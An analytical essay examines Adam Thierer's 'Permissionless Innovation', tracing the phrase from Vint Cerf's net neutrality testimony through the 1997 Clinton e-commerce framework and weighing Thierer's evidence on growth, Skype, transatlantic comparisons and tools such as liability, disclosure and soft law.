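# Adam Thierer's "Permissionless Innovation" and the case for allowing new technology by default

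## The book, its phrase and the internet policy behind it

"Permissionless innovation" is a default rule for technology policy under which people may try out new technologies and business models without first asking the state, and anyone who wants to stop them has to make the case. Internet engineers were using the phrase before it reached wider policy debates, where its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst. He made it the title of a short book in 2014 and of a much longer second edition in 2016. He wrote both at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia that calls itself a source of "market-oriented ideas". He had earlier worked at the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Progress & Freedom Foundation, think tanks broadly in favour of free markets, and he is now a senior fellow at another, the R Street Institute in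 Washington. Thierer (2014) openly advocates the idea and wants policymakers to "unapologetically embrace and defend" it.

### The permission question

Thierer begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must "seek the blessing of public officials" before they build and deploy something new. His early examples include taxi commissions' attempts to stop the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft, and New York State's demand for data on everyone who rented out a home in New York City through Airbnb. He also cites the Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. The agency later let the company return with a more limited product.

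Thierer contrasts two attitudes toward new technology. On the permissionless view, "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". An invention goes ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and people deal with any problems later. On the other view, the precautionary principle, officials restrict or disallow innovations "until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harm", whether to individuals, groups, cultural norms, existing laws or traditions. In practice, the two views differ in who bears the burden of proof. People usually don't know at first how dangerous a new product is, and until they do, the side with that burden loses.

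Thierer's definitions make the rival rule much stricter than his own. His rule applies "generally" and has an exception for serious harm. The rival rule, as he words it, requires proof that no harm of any kind will follow, a test hardly any product could pass. Many defenders of precaution hold a milder view. In remarks published in 2017 on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Thierer acknowledged that the precautionary principle takes many forms and is not always as rigid as its critics suggest. He added that people on his own side often use "permissionless innovation" loosely, as shorthand for "don't rush to regulate". He also admitted that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm, although both rules depend on that term.

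Thierer uses the legal terms ex ante, for rules applied beforehand, and ex post, for remedies after the event. A town regulates ex ante when it makes a restaurant pass a kitchen inspection before serving its first meal. A diner who gets food poisoning there and sues the owner is seeking an ex post remedy. Thierer does not rule out the inspection, but in the 2017 remarks he claims that where policy has to intervene, flexible ex post responses are "almost always preferable" to rigid ex ante controls.

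The first edition runs to about 95 pages and the second to just over 200, some fifty of them endnotes. The revised edition of *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016) adds a long comparison of American and European innovation policy over the previous two decades. This leads into a discussion of "global innovation arbitrage", Thierer's term for the way innovators move between countries in search of friendlier rules. Another new section addresses the question readers of the first edition asked him most often, which was when precaution makes sense. The book also has new material on automation and jobs, and a longer policy blueprint with eight recommendations and fuller case studies of drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and other technologies.

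The preface changed too. In 2014 Thierer warned that precautionary thinking was creeping into "modern information technology policy discussions", and in 2016 he dropped the word "information". He had always wanted to extend the rule from the internet to the physical economy, so this edit clarified his position more than it changed it. The second edition's preface also adds an explicit caveat that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position that denies any role for government". It says precaution may sometimes be necessary, provided that a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it in each case.

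### Whose permission?

Thierer does not claim to have coined the phrase, and in his 2017 remarks he said he had been unable to find out who used it first. People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, because she said that it is easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. Thierer considers this probably the most concise statement of the idea he has heard. But Hopper does not appear to have used the phrase itself, and she seems to have been giving general advice about trying new things, which applied to bosses as much as governments. Nabben and Zargham (2022), in *Permissionlessness*, a scholarly glossary entry, trace the ideal to the counterculture of the 1960s and 1970s and to the early internet, but they do not say who coined the phrase either.

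The history of a similar phrase, "innovation without permission", is easier to trace, and it involves a fight over telephone and cable companies. In *End Game*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2000) had already complained that AT&T decided what people could use the old telephone network for, and permitted new uses only if they suited its business model. The internet was the first large network built on a different principle. Then in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, lifted rules that had stopped broadband carriers from discriminating among the services that ran over their lines. Internet companies wanted Congress to restore such rules, a policy known as net neutrality.

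Vint Cerf, the most prominent engineer on their side, had helped to design the protocols that underpin the internet and was by then a vice president at Google. On 7 February 2006 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the old rules had opened the way to "what some have called 'innovation without permission'" (quoted in context weblog's *protect net neutrality!*, 2006). He attributed the phrase to others without naming them, but three weeks later a coalition of companies, libraries and consumer groups credited it to him in a letter to Congress, which the advocacy group Public Knowledge posted online (*Net Neutrality Letters*, 2006). In April the heads of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, eBay, Yahoo and IAC also used the phrase when they urged a House committee to limit network operators' power to "manipulate what consumers will see and do online" (Bezos, Diller and colleagues, 2006).

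Cerf gave the idea its fullest statement that June, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Prepared Statement of Vinton G. Cerf*, Cerf (2006) said that the internet's designers had left control with users at the edges of the network, so the network carried data without regard to the application. Tim Berners-Lee therefore did not have to "seek permission from network owners" before he released the software for the World Wide Web, as he would have had to on a cable system. Cerf argued that design alone could not preserve this freedom, because a company that owned the only line into a house could still block or slow whatever it disliked. He cited a 2004 FCC analysis in which 53 percent of Americans could choose between cable and telephone broadband, 28 percent had one option and 19 percent had none. Google therefore wanted a "minimally-intrusive net neutrality requirement in law".

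In the same testimony, Cerf praised policymakers who had seen that government "largely needed to get out of the way" of the commercial internet. He argued that this had worked because regulation kept the underlying telephone lines open, so nobody needed to regulate what travelled over them. He called the result "somewhat paradoxical".

The exact phrase "permissionless innovation" appears in the next round of the same dispute. In September 2009 the FCC's chairman, Julius Genachowski, announced that he would seek neutrality rules, in a speech about an internet that lets anyone "innovate without permission". The law professor Wendy Seltzer welcomed the speech in CircleID's *The Freedom to Innovate Without Permission* (2009). On 15 October Cerf and four other internet pioneers, Stephen Crocker, David Reed, Lauren Weinstein and Daniel Lynch, wrote to Genachowski in support. They argued that many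 successful companies had launched without having to negotiate special arrangements with internet service providers, and that future companies should have the same chance. They described themselves as advocates for "permissionless innovation" and put the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that they thought it was already in use. The sources traced here contain no earlier dated use of the phrase, but that falls well short of showing that any of the five invented it.

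Thierer cites Cerf in both editions, writing that Cerf credits permissionless innovation for the economic benefits of the internet. In the next sentence, Thierer writes that the internet lets entrepreneurs offer new services "without seeking the approval of regulators beforehand". But Cerf had been talking about the approval of telephone and cable companies, and he had wanted a regulator to restrain them. Thierer does not mention this difference at that point in the book.

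Geoffrey Manne, a legal scholar critical of net neutrality, complained in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014) that people were corrupting a good concept, which in his view Thierer had developed best. Manne held that the permission at issue was, or should be, permission from the government, not from private owners. Nobody objects to needing a landlord's consent to rent a room, he wrote, and a network or a song is also someone's property. One of his examples of the corrupted usage was the 2009 letter. In an update at the top of the post, he said he had been "reliably informed" that Cerf coined the term with private obstacles in mind, so by rights Manne's own version was the bastardised one. He still preferred his version and now said the original conception was simply wrong. He gave no source for the claim that Cerf coined the term, so it is best treated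 as hearsay.

Engineers had not drawn the line as sharply as Manne's correction implies. In the IETF's *Permissionless Innovation* (2013), Jari Arkko, chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, observed that Facebook had started without a permit, a new network of its own or a commercial negotiation, which covers both kinds of permission. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, a post for the Internet Society, contrasted the internet with closed telecommunications networks, where only the operator could launch a service, under strict regulation. She was responding to a dispute at NETmundial, an internet governance meeting in Brazil, where commenters had read the phrase in a draft text as an attack on the rule of law and on intellectual property. She replied that it had never meant that, and that innovators still had to work within technical standards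 and local laws. Thierer therefore took the governmental half of an existing meaning, made it his whole definition and extended it from the internet to cars, drones and medical devices.

How much this matters depends partly on facts about markets. Manne granted that private permission might be a problem if a true monopolist required it, and Cerf used figures showing that nearly half of Americans lacked a choice of broadband provider to suggest that the market was not far from monopoly. But a neutrality rule also restricts the companies that run the networks in advance, so applying Thierer's default consistently would put the burden of proof on Cerf. A commentator for the Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint about a later FCC proposal in *Wait--I Thought "Permissionless Innovation" Was a Thing?*, noting that the rules seemed to grant permissionless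 innovation to companies at the edge of the network and deny it to network providers.

### The Clinton administration's framework

Thierer argues that the American government once adopted his rule. His main evidence is the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which President Clinton released on 1 July 1997. An interagency team wrote it after consulting industry and consumer groups, and the names of Clinton and Vice President Al Gore appear at the end. The 2014 edition's account of how the internet opened to commerce does not mention the document, but by 2016 Thierer was calling it a "succinct and bold market-oriented vision for cyberspace governance".

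The White House's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce has five principles, and Thierer quotes from three of them. The first is that private business should take the lead, and the internet should develop as a "market driven arena" without the kind of regulation that other industries face. The second is that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, including new and unnecessary regulations, procedures and taxes. The third is that where government must be involved, it should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment for commerce". The other two principles are that governments should respect the internet's decentralised character, since rules developed over sixty years for telephone, radio and television may not fit it, and that the legal framework should be consistent across borders. In the full text, the White House added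 that governments should regulate only as a necessary means to an important goal on which there is broad consensus, which is close to Thierer's burden of proof.

Thierer's quotation from the third principle, however, omits the next sentence in the executive summary, which says that intervention is meant to ensure competition, protect intellectual property and privacy, prevent fraud, foster transparency and help settle disputes, "not to regulate". The drafters evidently saw these as the ordinary law that a market needs. But a good deal of law fits under those headings, and the nine issue areas that follow the principles contain a fair amount of it.

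In some of the nine areas, the administration did want little government involvement. It proposed a tariff-free internet and no new taxes on online commerce, and it wanted the marketplace to set technical standards. For content, it preferred ratings and filtering software to broadcasting rules, although it called government action against fraudulent and deceptive selling "appropriate". It considered detailed rules for electronic payments premature and advised monitoring the experiments case by case, but added that government might later have to act to keep payment systems sound.

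Elsewhere it called for new law. It supported a uniform commercial code for domestic and international online trade, so that courts would recognise electronic contracts and signatures. On telecommunications, it endorsed independent regulators and "open access to networks on a non-discriminatory basis", mainly in response to foreign telephone monopolies. Thierer uses the document to illustrate freedom from government, but it included the same concern about network owners that Cerf raised in his testimony nine years later.

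The administration took a firm position on copyright because sellers had to know that nobody would steal their work. It considered an "adequate and effective legal framework" necessary for this, alongside technical protection. It was drafting legislation to carry out two treaties concluded in December 1996 at the World Intellectual Property Organization. The treaties did not settle whether online services should be liable for their users' infringements, and the White House left that to Congress. Manne would see no conflict between this policy and permissionless innovation, since he reads a copyright licence as a private contract, but someone who uses the phrase in its older, broader sense might well see one.

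The privacy section says companies should tell people what data they collect and how they will use it, give them a meaningful choice, and offer redress to those harmed by misuse. The administration preferred that industry do this through self-regulation, but said that if this did not provide effective protection, "we will reevaluate this policy". It was blunter about children's data, saying that the problem needed prompt attention and that without it "government action may be required".

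Encryption fits Thierer's description least well. The administration had loosened export controls on commercial encryption products, and it described the system it wanted as voluntary and market-driven. But the system would include key recovery, in which someone keeps a means of unlocking encrypted data so that owners can retrieve it if they lose a key and police can read it with lawful authority. The White House was working with Congress on legislation to govern the release of this recovery information to law enforcement. Thierer's summary of the Framework leaves this part out. In the 2016 edition, he urges officials to promote robust encryption instead of restricting it.

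This does not make the summary wrong about the default. The accompanying directive, published as *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), is if anything better evidence for Thierer than the passages he quotes. Clinton told the heads of departments and agencies to be guided by the five principles and gave them thirteen orders, several with a twelve-month deadline. The orders are mostly to negotiate, encourage or oppose. Agencies were to win agreement that internet trade would be free of tariffs, seek ratification of the copyright treaties, encourage privacy codes and filtering tools, and resist foreign governments that tried to impose technical standards. None of the orders creates a licence or approval that a new online business would need. However, Clinton leaves the word "minimalist" out of his restatement of the third principle, and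 he opens it by saying that government involvement may prove necessary to "facilitate electronic commerce and protect consumers".

The Framework was a statement of policy and bound nobody outside the executive branch. For law, Thierer points to two acts of Congress, one before the Framework and one after. Section 230, a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, protects online intermediaries from liability for what their users post. A person defamed on a discussion site can sue whoever wrote the post but generally cannot sue the site. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without Section 230, though whether any of these policies caused the boom is a separate question. The provision is an unusual item on his list because it removes an ex post remedy, the kind his doctrine normally relies on.

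The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred discriminatory taxes on the internet, such as a tax on an online purchase that would not apply to the same purchase in a shop. A year earlier, the Framework had included a similar recommendation that states apply no new taxes to electronic commerce. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon recalled in *Wyden Testifies on Net Neutrality at Commerce Committee Hearing* (2006) that a bipartisan group of senators had written the law after concluding that the internet already faced such taxes. He testified on 7 February 2006, at the hearing where Cerf spoke of innovation without permission.

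## The argument and evidence for allowing innovation by default

Thierer's case for allowing new technology by default starts with economic growth. He argues that, over the long run, people get richer and healthier mainly because someone finds a better way of doing things, so a policy that discourages the search lowers living standards generally. He cites a Department of Commerce white paper by Arti Rai, Stuart Graham and Mark Doms that links innovation to three-quarters of American growth since the Second World War. Two academic studies he cites alongside it attribute only 30 to 34 percent of growth in Western countries to technological progress, but he treats the findings as if they agreed. One of these studies, by Scott Baier, Gerald Dwyer and Robert Tamura, measures total factor productivity, the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, which reflects good institutions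 as well as inventions.

Even a third of growth is a large contribution from technology, but a policymaker needs to know what a particular rule would stop. A country could get most of its prosperity from technology and still lose very little by requiring drone pilots to pass a test.

People also struggle to predict which uses of a technology will matter. In 1982 a handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned users of ARPAnet, the government network that preceded the internet, that sending email over it for commercial profit was "both anti-social and illegal". Thierer supposes that whoever made this rule could not imagine what commerce would do with the network. Executives made similar mistakes. In December 2006 Ed Colligan, who ran the smartphone maker Palm, said that computer companies were "not going to just walk in" to his business, and Apple introduced the iPhone a month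 later. Colligan's mistake hurt Palm, but a regulator who acted on the same belief could have stopped everyone. Still, people are as ignorant of a technology's dangers as of its benefits, so ignorance alone is not a reason to put the burden of proof on either side.

Thierer relies on Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist whose book *Searching for Safety* (1988) criticized what he called "trial without error". Wildavsky argued that people who must know how something will turn out before they try it can't do anything at all. He also argued that rules that make it harder to try new things can leave existing dangers in place, because some of the attempts people abandon would have reduced them. For example, if a better brake takes a long time to approve, drivers have to keep using the old one in the meantime.

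Trial and error teaches people something only if the errors are small enough to survive, show up fairly soon and can be traced to their cause. A clumsy search engine meets these conditions because users soon notice its faults and leave, but a chemical that causes cancer after thirty years does not. Thierer himself makes an exception for some irreversible harms. Wildavsky's argument is much stronger against a demand for proof of safety than against testing in stages. A company that tries a drug on a few hundred volunteers before selling it to millions is learning by trial and error too, while exposing fewer people to the errors.

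Both editions of the book also use an idea from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist, who complained that people judge a policy by the effects they can see and ignore the rest. The victims of a harmful product that a regulator approves can go to the newspapers, but the people who would have benefited from a useful product it blocks never find out, so nobody complains. Thierer's main example of this opportunity cost is the ban on commercial use of the early internet. He argues that people could see what the ban had prevented only after it ended and a boom followed.

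Thierer's example doesn't isolate the effect of ending the ban as well as he suggests, because computers also became cheaper and the web arrived in the same period. Email, which he lists among the innovations that took off after commercialisation, already existed when MIT wrote its handbook. Bastiat's point also applies to the benefits of regulation, since nobody can name the people a safety rule has saved. A good version of the benefit-cost analysis that Thierer requires would count both the people a rule saves and the people it harms by preventing innovation.

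Thierer devotes a chapter to the claim that people are good at living with the side effects of new technology, which would make allowing it by default less risky. He describes a cycle of resistance, gradual adaptation and assimilation. In 1858 the New York Times called the telegraph "too fast for the truth", and by 1899 it was complaining about "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers. In 1966 Life magazine worried about cheap bugging devices. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates objected that its software scanned messages to choose advertisements, but by the summer of 2012 the service had 425 million users. Much of the adaptation happens through manners. Train companies set aside quiet cars, and some groups of friends stack their phones in the middle of the restaurant table and make the first person to reach for one pay the bill.

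These are all communication or information technologies that survived, and the harms people feared from them were mostly to privacy and good manners. Thierer's case studies do not include asbestos or leaded petrol, and many countries adapted to those by banning them. His history of the camera also slightly weakens his argument. He presents Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 essay "The Right to Privacy" as an example of alarm about photography, but that essay helped to create the privacy lawsuits that he now recommends as a remedy, so the alarm was part of how people adapted.

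If all of this holds, there is good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. People usually notice and fix the problems that follow when a technology is wrongly allowed, but they don't notice what they lose when one is wrongly banned. This argument is about typical cases, as Thierer's claim that the upsides of innovation "almost always outweigh" the downsides suggests. A default that is right nineteen times in twenty can still do more harm than good if the twentieth case is bad enough. Thierer also values the freedom to experiment for its own sake, and anyone who agrees will want the default even where it produces less economic growth than hoped.

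### Free World Dialup and Skype

Thierer's most concrete example of the harm from asking permission is Free World Dialup, a service from the American entrepreneur Jeff Pulver that let people with broadband call one another over the internet for free. The FCC might have decided to regulate it as a telephone company, so Pulver's lawyer, Jonathan Askin, advised him to ask the agency for a ruling first. In Askin's account, which Thierer quotes, the answer took 18 months, and Skype, whose foreign founders had not asked, gained a two-year head start. Free World Dialup eventually shut down.

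The dates don't quite fit this story. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2004), Pulver filed his petition on 5 February 2003 and the commission adopted its decision just over a year later, on 12 February 2004. Even Verizon's *Permissionless innovation on the internet* (2013), a blog post that retells Askin's story sympathetically, puts the wait at "more than a year". Skype came out on 29 August 2003, almost seven months after the petition was filed, so it had less than six months to exploit the delay. The earlier months of waiting may have kept Free World Dialup from building a lead of its own, but the service was still active. In December 2003, Converge Digest's *Free World Dialup Announces Free VoIP-to-PSTN for the Holidays* reported that it had 85,000 members and was letting them call ordinary telephones in the United States and Canada free until the end of the year.

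Pulver had also chosen to ask the FCC how the law classified his service. The telephone companies BellSouth, SBC and AT&T argued that he had not shown any controversy for the FCC to settle. The commission disagreed and found that the classification was uncertain. It said its order would "remove barriers to investment and deployment", which implies that legal doubt had been a barrier. This supports a more modest version of Thierer's point, that investors may hold back when an old rule might cover a new product, even though nobody has banned it.

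Comparing two companies can't show how much the regulator affected the outcome, because their products may also have differed in ways that users cared about. Members of Free World Dialup had to configure a special phone or install software, and then call one another on five- or six-digit numbers.

The FCC ruled in Pulver's favour, exempting the service from telephone regulation as long as it only connected its own members over broadband. Copps objected in *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps, Dissenting* that "we leap before we look", complaining that the commission had not worked out what the decision meant for law enforcement, public safety or universal service, the policy of keeping telephone service available to everyone. The majority said it would take up police concerns about wiretaps in a separate proceeding. So the regulator in this cautionary tale ended up doing roughly what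 Thierer recommends, allowing the service and dealing with the problems later.

Skype is also an awkward example for Thierer, who thinks European policy smothers technology companies, because Skype was a European company with headquarters in Luxembourg. EBay bought it in 2005, and Microsoft acquired it in 2011 and shut it down in May 2025.

### The United States, Europe and China

Thierer says American and European policy split in the mid-1990s. The European Union adopted a Data Protection Directive in 1995 that restricted what companies could do with personal data, while the United States took the approach of the 1997 Framework. To compare the results, he cites a 2014 ranking of the world's most innovative companies by the consultancy Booz & Company, in which nine of the top ten were American. He also notes that of the 15 most valuable internet companies in 2015, 11 were American and none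 were European.

The Booz ranking is weak evidence about internet policy. Nine of its ten companies were American, and the other was Samsung, from South Korea. But the nine included Tesla, 3M, General Electric and Procter & Gamble, which the ranking lists as automotive, industrial or consumer companies. They also included IBM, which Thierer describes five pages earlier as "a shadow of the company that once ruled the computing marketplace".

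He does not say where the other four internet companies came from. *Internet Trends 2015*, a slide presentation by the venture capitalist Mary Meeker, has the same count for May of that year, and all four were Chinese (Meeker, 2015). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and JD.com were together worth about $542 billion, or 22 percent of the total for the 15. China's government licenses websites, censors them and blocks several of the American companies on the list, so companies evidently do not need a permissive government to grow very large. A defender of Thierer could reply that the Chinese companies were sheltered from foreign competition as they grew, and that a high share price does not prove that a company is inventive. Both points are fair, but the second applies to the American companies as well.

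Meeker's presentation also has figures for 1995, which help with the timing.

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the top 15, December 1995 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Companies in the top 15, May 2015 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of world internet users, 1995 | 61% | 0% | 22% |
| Share of world internet users, 2014 | 10% | 23% | 19% |

The 1995 list is loose. Its only non-American entries are the German publisher Axel Springer and a Canadian company. But American companies plainly dominated the industry before Congress passed Section 230 and Clinton released the Framework, so those policies can't have created the lead, though they may have protected it. The opening of the network to commerce in the early 1990s, which Thierer also credits, is a better explanation, but so is the fact that most internet users at the time were American.

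Something other than the number of users held European companies back, however. In 2014 Europe had almost twice America's share of the world's internet users, but by Meeker's count it had none of the top 15 companies the following spring.

### Whether regulation caused the gap

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, agrees that American companies lead but doubts that strict European rules are the reason. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes the lead to more basic features of the American system that the EU has not managed to reproduce. Europe is still divided into national markets and languages, so a start-up that succeeds in one country must repeat much of the work in the next. Europe's capital markets offer less money for risky companies, and its bankruptcy law is harder on founders who fail. The United States has also done better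 at attracting talented immigrants.

Thierer's own sources support part of this. He quotes several people who blame a European stigma about business failure, and his endnotes include passages on Europe's need for more risk capital and its lack of the financial networks that help start-ups grow. He attributes both the fear of failure and the strict data rules to the same cautious attitude. That may be so, but a government can reform its bankruptcy code without changing its privacy law, and if Bradford is right, the bankruptcy reform would do more good.

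The comparison also makes the United States and Europe seem more uniform than they were. In his discussion of global innovation arbitrage, Thierer names industries that American regulators might drive abroad, including drones, driverless cars and genetic testing. He presents the United Kingdom as more welcoming, but it then belonged to the EU and had to follow the same Data Protection Directive. Amazon had written to the American aviation regulator threatening to move more of its drone research overseas. A threat in a lobbying letter doesn't prove that a company will leave, but rules on test flights plausibly affect where companies run their tests. This claim about particular rules in particular industries is easier to believe than one about the attitudes of whole continents.

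A better test compares similar companies before and after a rule changes, and Thierer quotes one in an endnote. In a 2012 study for the consultancy Analysis Group, the economist Josh Lerner examined venture capital investment in online advertising companies after the EU passed its e-Privacy Directive, which tightened the rules on collecting personal data electronically. Lerner compared European companies with American ones and estimated that the directive reduced investment in the European companies by about $249 million over the eight and a half years to the end of 2010. Because he thought venture capital produces more innovation per dollar than corporate research, he suggested that the loss might equal $750 million to $1 billion of ordinary research spending.

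This is more direct evidence for Thierer than any ranking, because it isolates one kind of rule and the businesses most exposed to it. But the effect is small, about $29 million a year for a whole continent, when Twitter, the least valuable company on Meeker's 2015 list, was worth $24 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a little early money can grow into a very large company, but an effect this small leaves much that Bradford's explanations could account for. Lerner's figure also excludes any benefit to the people whose data the directive protected. The data end more than seven years before the EU's stricter General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, so they can't show that law's effects.

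The debate has intensified since. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* contrasts Bradford's article with a 2025 speech in which the American vice president, JD Vance, told the EU that its digital rules had made it "late to the race" in artificial intelligence. The EU has begun trying to simplify those rules. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, links the intensified debate to Europe's "renewed focus on competitiveness". Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the report.

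EU officials may be simplifying their rules because the rules deterred investment, or because companies and the American government pressed them to. The change of direction is therefore not proof that they think the rules deterred investment. But if Europe loosens its rules while its capital markets and bankruptcy laws stay much as they are, researchers will have a far better test of Thierer's claim than a ranking from 2015.

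### Who bears the cost of learning

Even if allowing innovation by default makes society richer over time, the people who get hurt while society learns from a new technology are often not the people who gain. Thierer mentions that smartphones endanger people when drivers use them at the wheel. A driver's convenience may lead to the injury of a pedestrian who never agreed to take part in the experiment, and what society learns from the accident does little to help that pedestrian. Gmail raises a milder version of the problem. Its 425 million users accepted advertising in return for free storage, but the people who wrote to them had not agreed to that exchange.

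The adaptation argument tends to obscure who bears the losses because it considers society as a whole. "We prevailed and prospered," Thierer writes of earlier upheavals, but the workers who lost a trade to a new machine and the people who prospered from it may have been different people. Michael Sacasas, one of his critics, makes a related complaint in a passage that Thierer quotes in an endnote, saying that today's problems with technology don't go away just because earlier generations had similar ones.

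Thierer accepts that new technology can destroy a job, a business or an entire profession, and that muddling through "isn't always neat or pretty". Part of his reply is that restrictions also harm people, such as patients who wait for a medical device while regulators review it. He also doubts that existing rules protect the vulnerable. He thinks taxi regulation mostly protected taxi companies from competition, at their passengers' expense. This is a good answer to an established firm that wants protection from a rival, but a much weaker one to the pedestrian.

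On jobs, Thierer cites research finding that companies making heavy use of industrial robots had added 1.25 million jobs over six years. That figure doesn't count the jobs that their less automated competitors may have cut. He is more candid when he draws on James Bessen's book *Learning by Doing*, which argues that ordinary workers must acquire new skills before a technological revolution benefits them, and that this is "a slow and difficult process". Thierer takes comfort that living standards eventually rose, but such gains may come too late for a worker of fifty-five.

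For more direct injuries, Thierer usually looks to the courts. He writes that the operator of a drone that hurts someone could be liable for the damage, just as a motorist is. Liability helps an injured bystander who can identify the operator and prove the case, if the operator can pay.

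## Tools for dealing with harm after it occurs

Besides lawsuits, Thierer offers other alternatives to advance approval. In the sixth chapter of the 2016 edition, he sorts society's possible responses to a risky technology into four kinds. Prohibition means banning the product or suppressing information about it. Anticipatory regulation means controlling it beforehand through licences, mandates or restrictive default settings. Resiliency covers education, labelling, tools that let users protect themselves, and industry self-regulation. Adaptation means learning to live with the risk through experience, coping and social norms. A government could respond to camera drones, for example, by banning them, licensing their pilots, teaching people to fly them considerately, or leaving neighbours to work out norms for themselves.

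Thierer links prohibition and anticipatory regulation to the precautionary principle and prefers resiliency and adaptation, which he calls "bottom-up". His scale of responses omits lawsuits, although he relies on them heavily later in the same chapter. They don't fit the scale well, because a court is hardly bottom-up and a large enough award of damages can end a product as surely as a ban.

### What the blueprint contains

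The chapter makes eight recommendations. The most general is forbearance, meaning that officials should resist ruling on every new development. Another is to "deregulate down" when an old industry complains that its new rival faces fewer rules. For example, Thierer would respond to taxi companies' complaints about Uber by relaxing the rules for taxis. That works well for a cap on the number of cabs, but less well for a rule that protects passengers, who would then have that protection in neither taxis nor Ubers.

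The other recommendations contain more specific tools.

| Tool | Who acts | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Education and digital literacy | Schools, companies and government agencies | A new technology comes into wide use |
| Privacy and security "by design" | The company that builds the product | Pressure from customers, the press or its own staff |
| Tort, property and contract law | The injured person, then a court | An injury, a trespass or a broken promise |
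| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) action | The agency, which enforces consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive business practice |
| Disclosure | The seller, by choice or under a rule | A product goes on sale |
| Expiry dates for technology rules | Congress or the agency that made the rule | Eighteen months to two years pass |
| Benefit-cost analysis | The agency that wants a rule | Someone proposes a rule |

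Only the court cases and the FTC's enforcement mainly address harm after it occurs. Education, design and disclosure are meant to prevent harm. The last two tools restrain regulators rather than companies.

Thierer's education proposals are mostly about children and the internet. He praises OnGuard Online, a site that the FTC ran with more than a dozen other federal agencies, and a Fordham University programme that taught middle school students about passwords and their online reputations. He also cites older public campaigns against forest fires, litter and driving without a seat belt. The seat belt campaign is an awkward example of education, because federal rules have required belts in new cars since the 1960s and nearly every state penalises adults who don't wear them. Education also can't help much when the person at risk has no control over the danger, such as a pedestrian whom a driverless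 car fails to notice.

"By design" means engineers build protection into a product from the start, for example by requiring the user's permission before the product shares data with another company. As evidence that companies take this seriously, Thierer notes that the International Association of Privacy Professionals grew from a few hundred members in 2000 to almost 14,000 in 83 countries by 2013. But some of those countries had strict privacy laws, so voluntary effort can't explain all of the growth. The tool is weakest when a company makes its money from something its privacy staff would like to limit.

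When harm does occur, Thierer wants people to try existing law before regulation, though he accepts that some regulation is necessary. He borrows the legal scholar Richard Epstein's phrase for this approach, "simple rules for a complex world". Under tort law, a company can owe damages because it was careless, its design was defective or it failed to warn users, and under strict liability it can owe them even if it took care. Property law covers trespass, and many states also have "Peeping Tom" laws that could apply to a drone at a bedroom window. Contract law holds companies to their promises, and class actions let many people with small losses sue together. Thierer likes that this system is "restitution-based, not permission-based", and he expects the fear of lawsuits to make products safer over time. But these remedies require somebody to notice the injury, trace it to a defendant and be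 able to afford the case. This is difficult when a product slightly raises the risk of a common illness, or when thousands of databases might have leaked the same address.

The FTC can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Its policy treats a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The policy ordinarily excludes emotional harm. Thierer approves of the emphasis on concrete injury, but it means the test fits a stolen credit card number much better than the distress of having one's medical history exposed. The agency's power over deception also has a gap, because it is harder to show that a company broke its promises if it made very few.

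If none of these tools is enough, Thierer prefers disclosure to stricter rules. His examples are film ratings, video game labels and website privacy policies. Labels help buyers who read and understand them, but they don't protect bystanders. A compulsory label is also a rule imposed before any harm occurs, though a mild one.

Thierer would have every new technology law or regulation expire within two years and would put existing ones through the same review. Legislators could renew any rule they still thought sensible. Congress did something similar with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a law he admires. It first passed the act for three years and renewed it several times before making it permanent in 2016. But two years may be too short to learn whether a rule works, and a company that dislikes a rule can wait for it to expire. Because the proposal covers all technology laws, it would presumably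 also require Congress to keep renewing Section 230, which Thierer considers essential to the internet.

The last tool is strict benefit-cost analysis, in which an agency explains why a rule is needed, compares the alternatives, including doing nothing, and estimates what each would cost and achieve. A White House office already requires this of many agencies, but Thierer complains that officials often ignore the requirement and that it does not bind the FTC or the FCC. He also wants agencies to repeat the analysis after a rule takes effect. The second analysis may be more useful than the first, because nobody has good figures for a technology's benefits or dangers before it is in use. Thierer places the burden of proof on those who want a rule, so missing figures count against it.

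### Soft law and its record

By the time the second edition appeared, American agencies were often managing new technology through soft law, which doesn't fit neatly into the table. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes of conduct, standards and negotiated best practices. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines it as a programme that creates "substantial expectations that are not directly enforceable by the government". A Mercatus Center list of forms of soft law also includes "sandboxes", trial arrangements in which a regulator lets companies operate under alternative rules.

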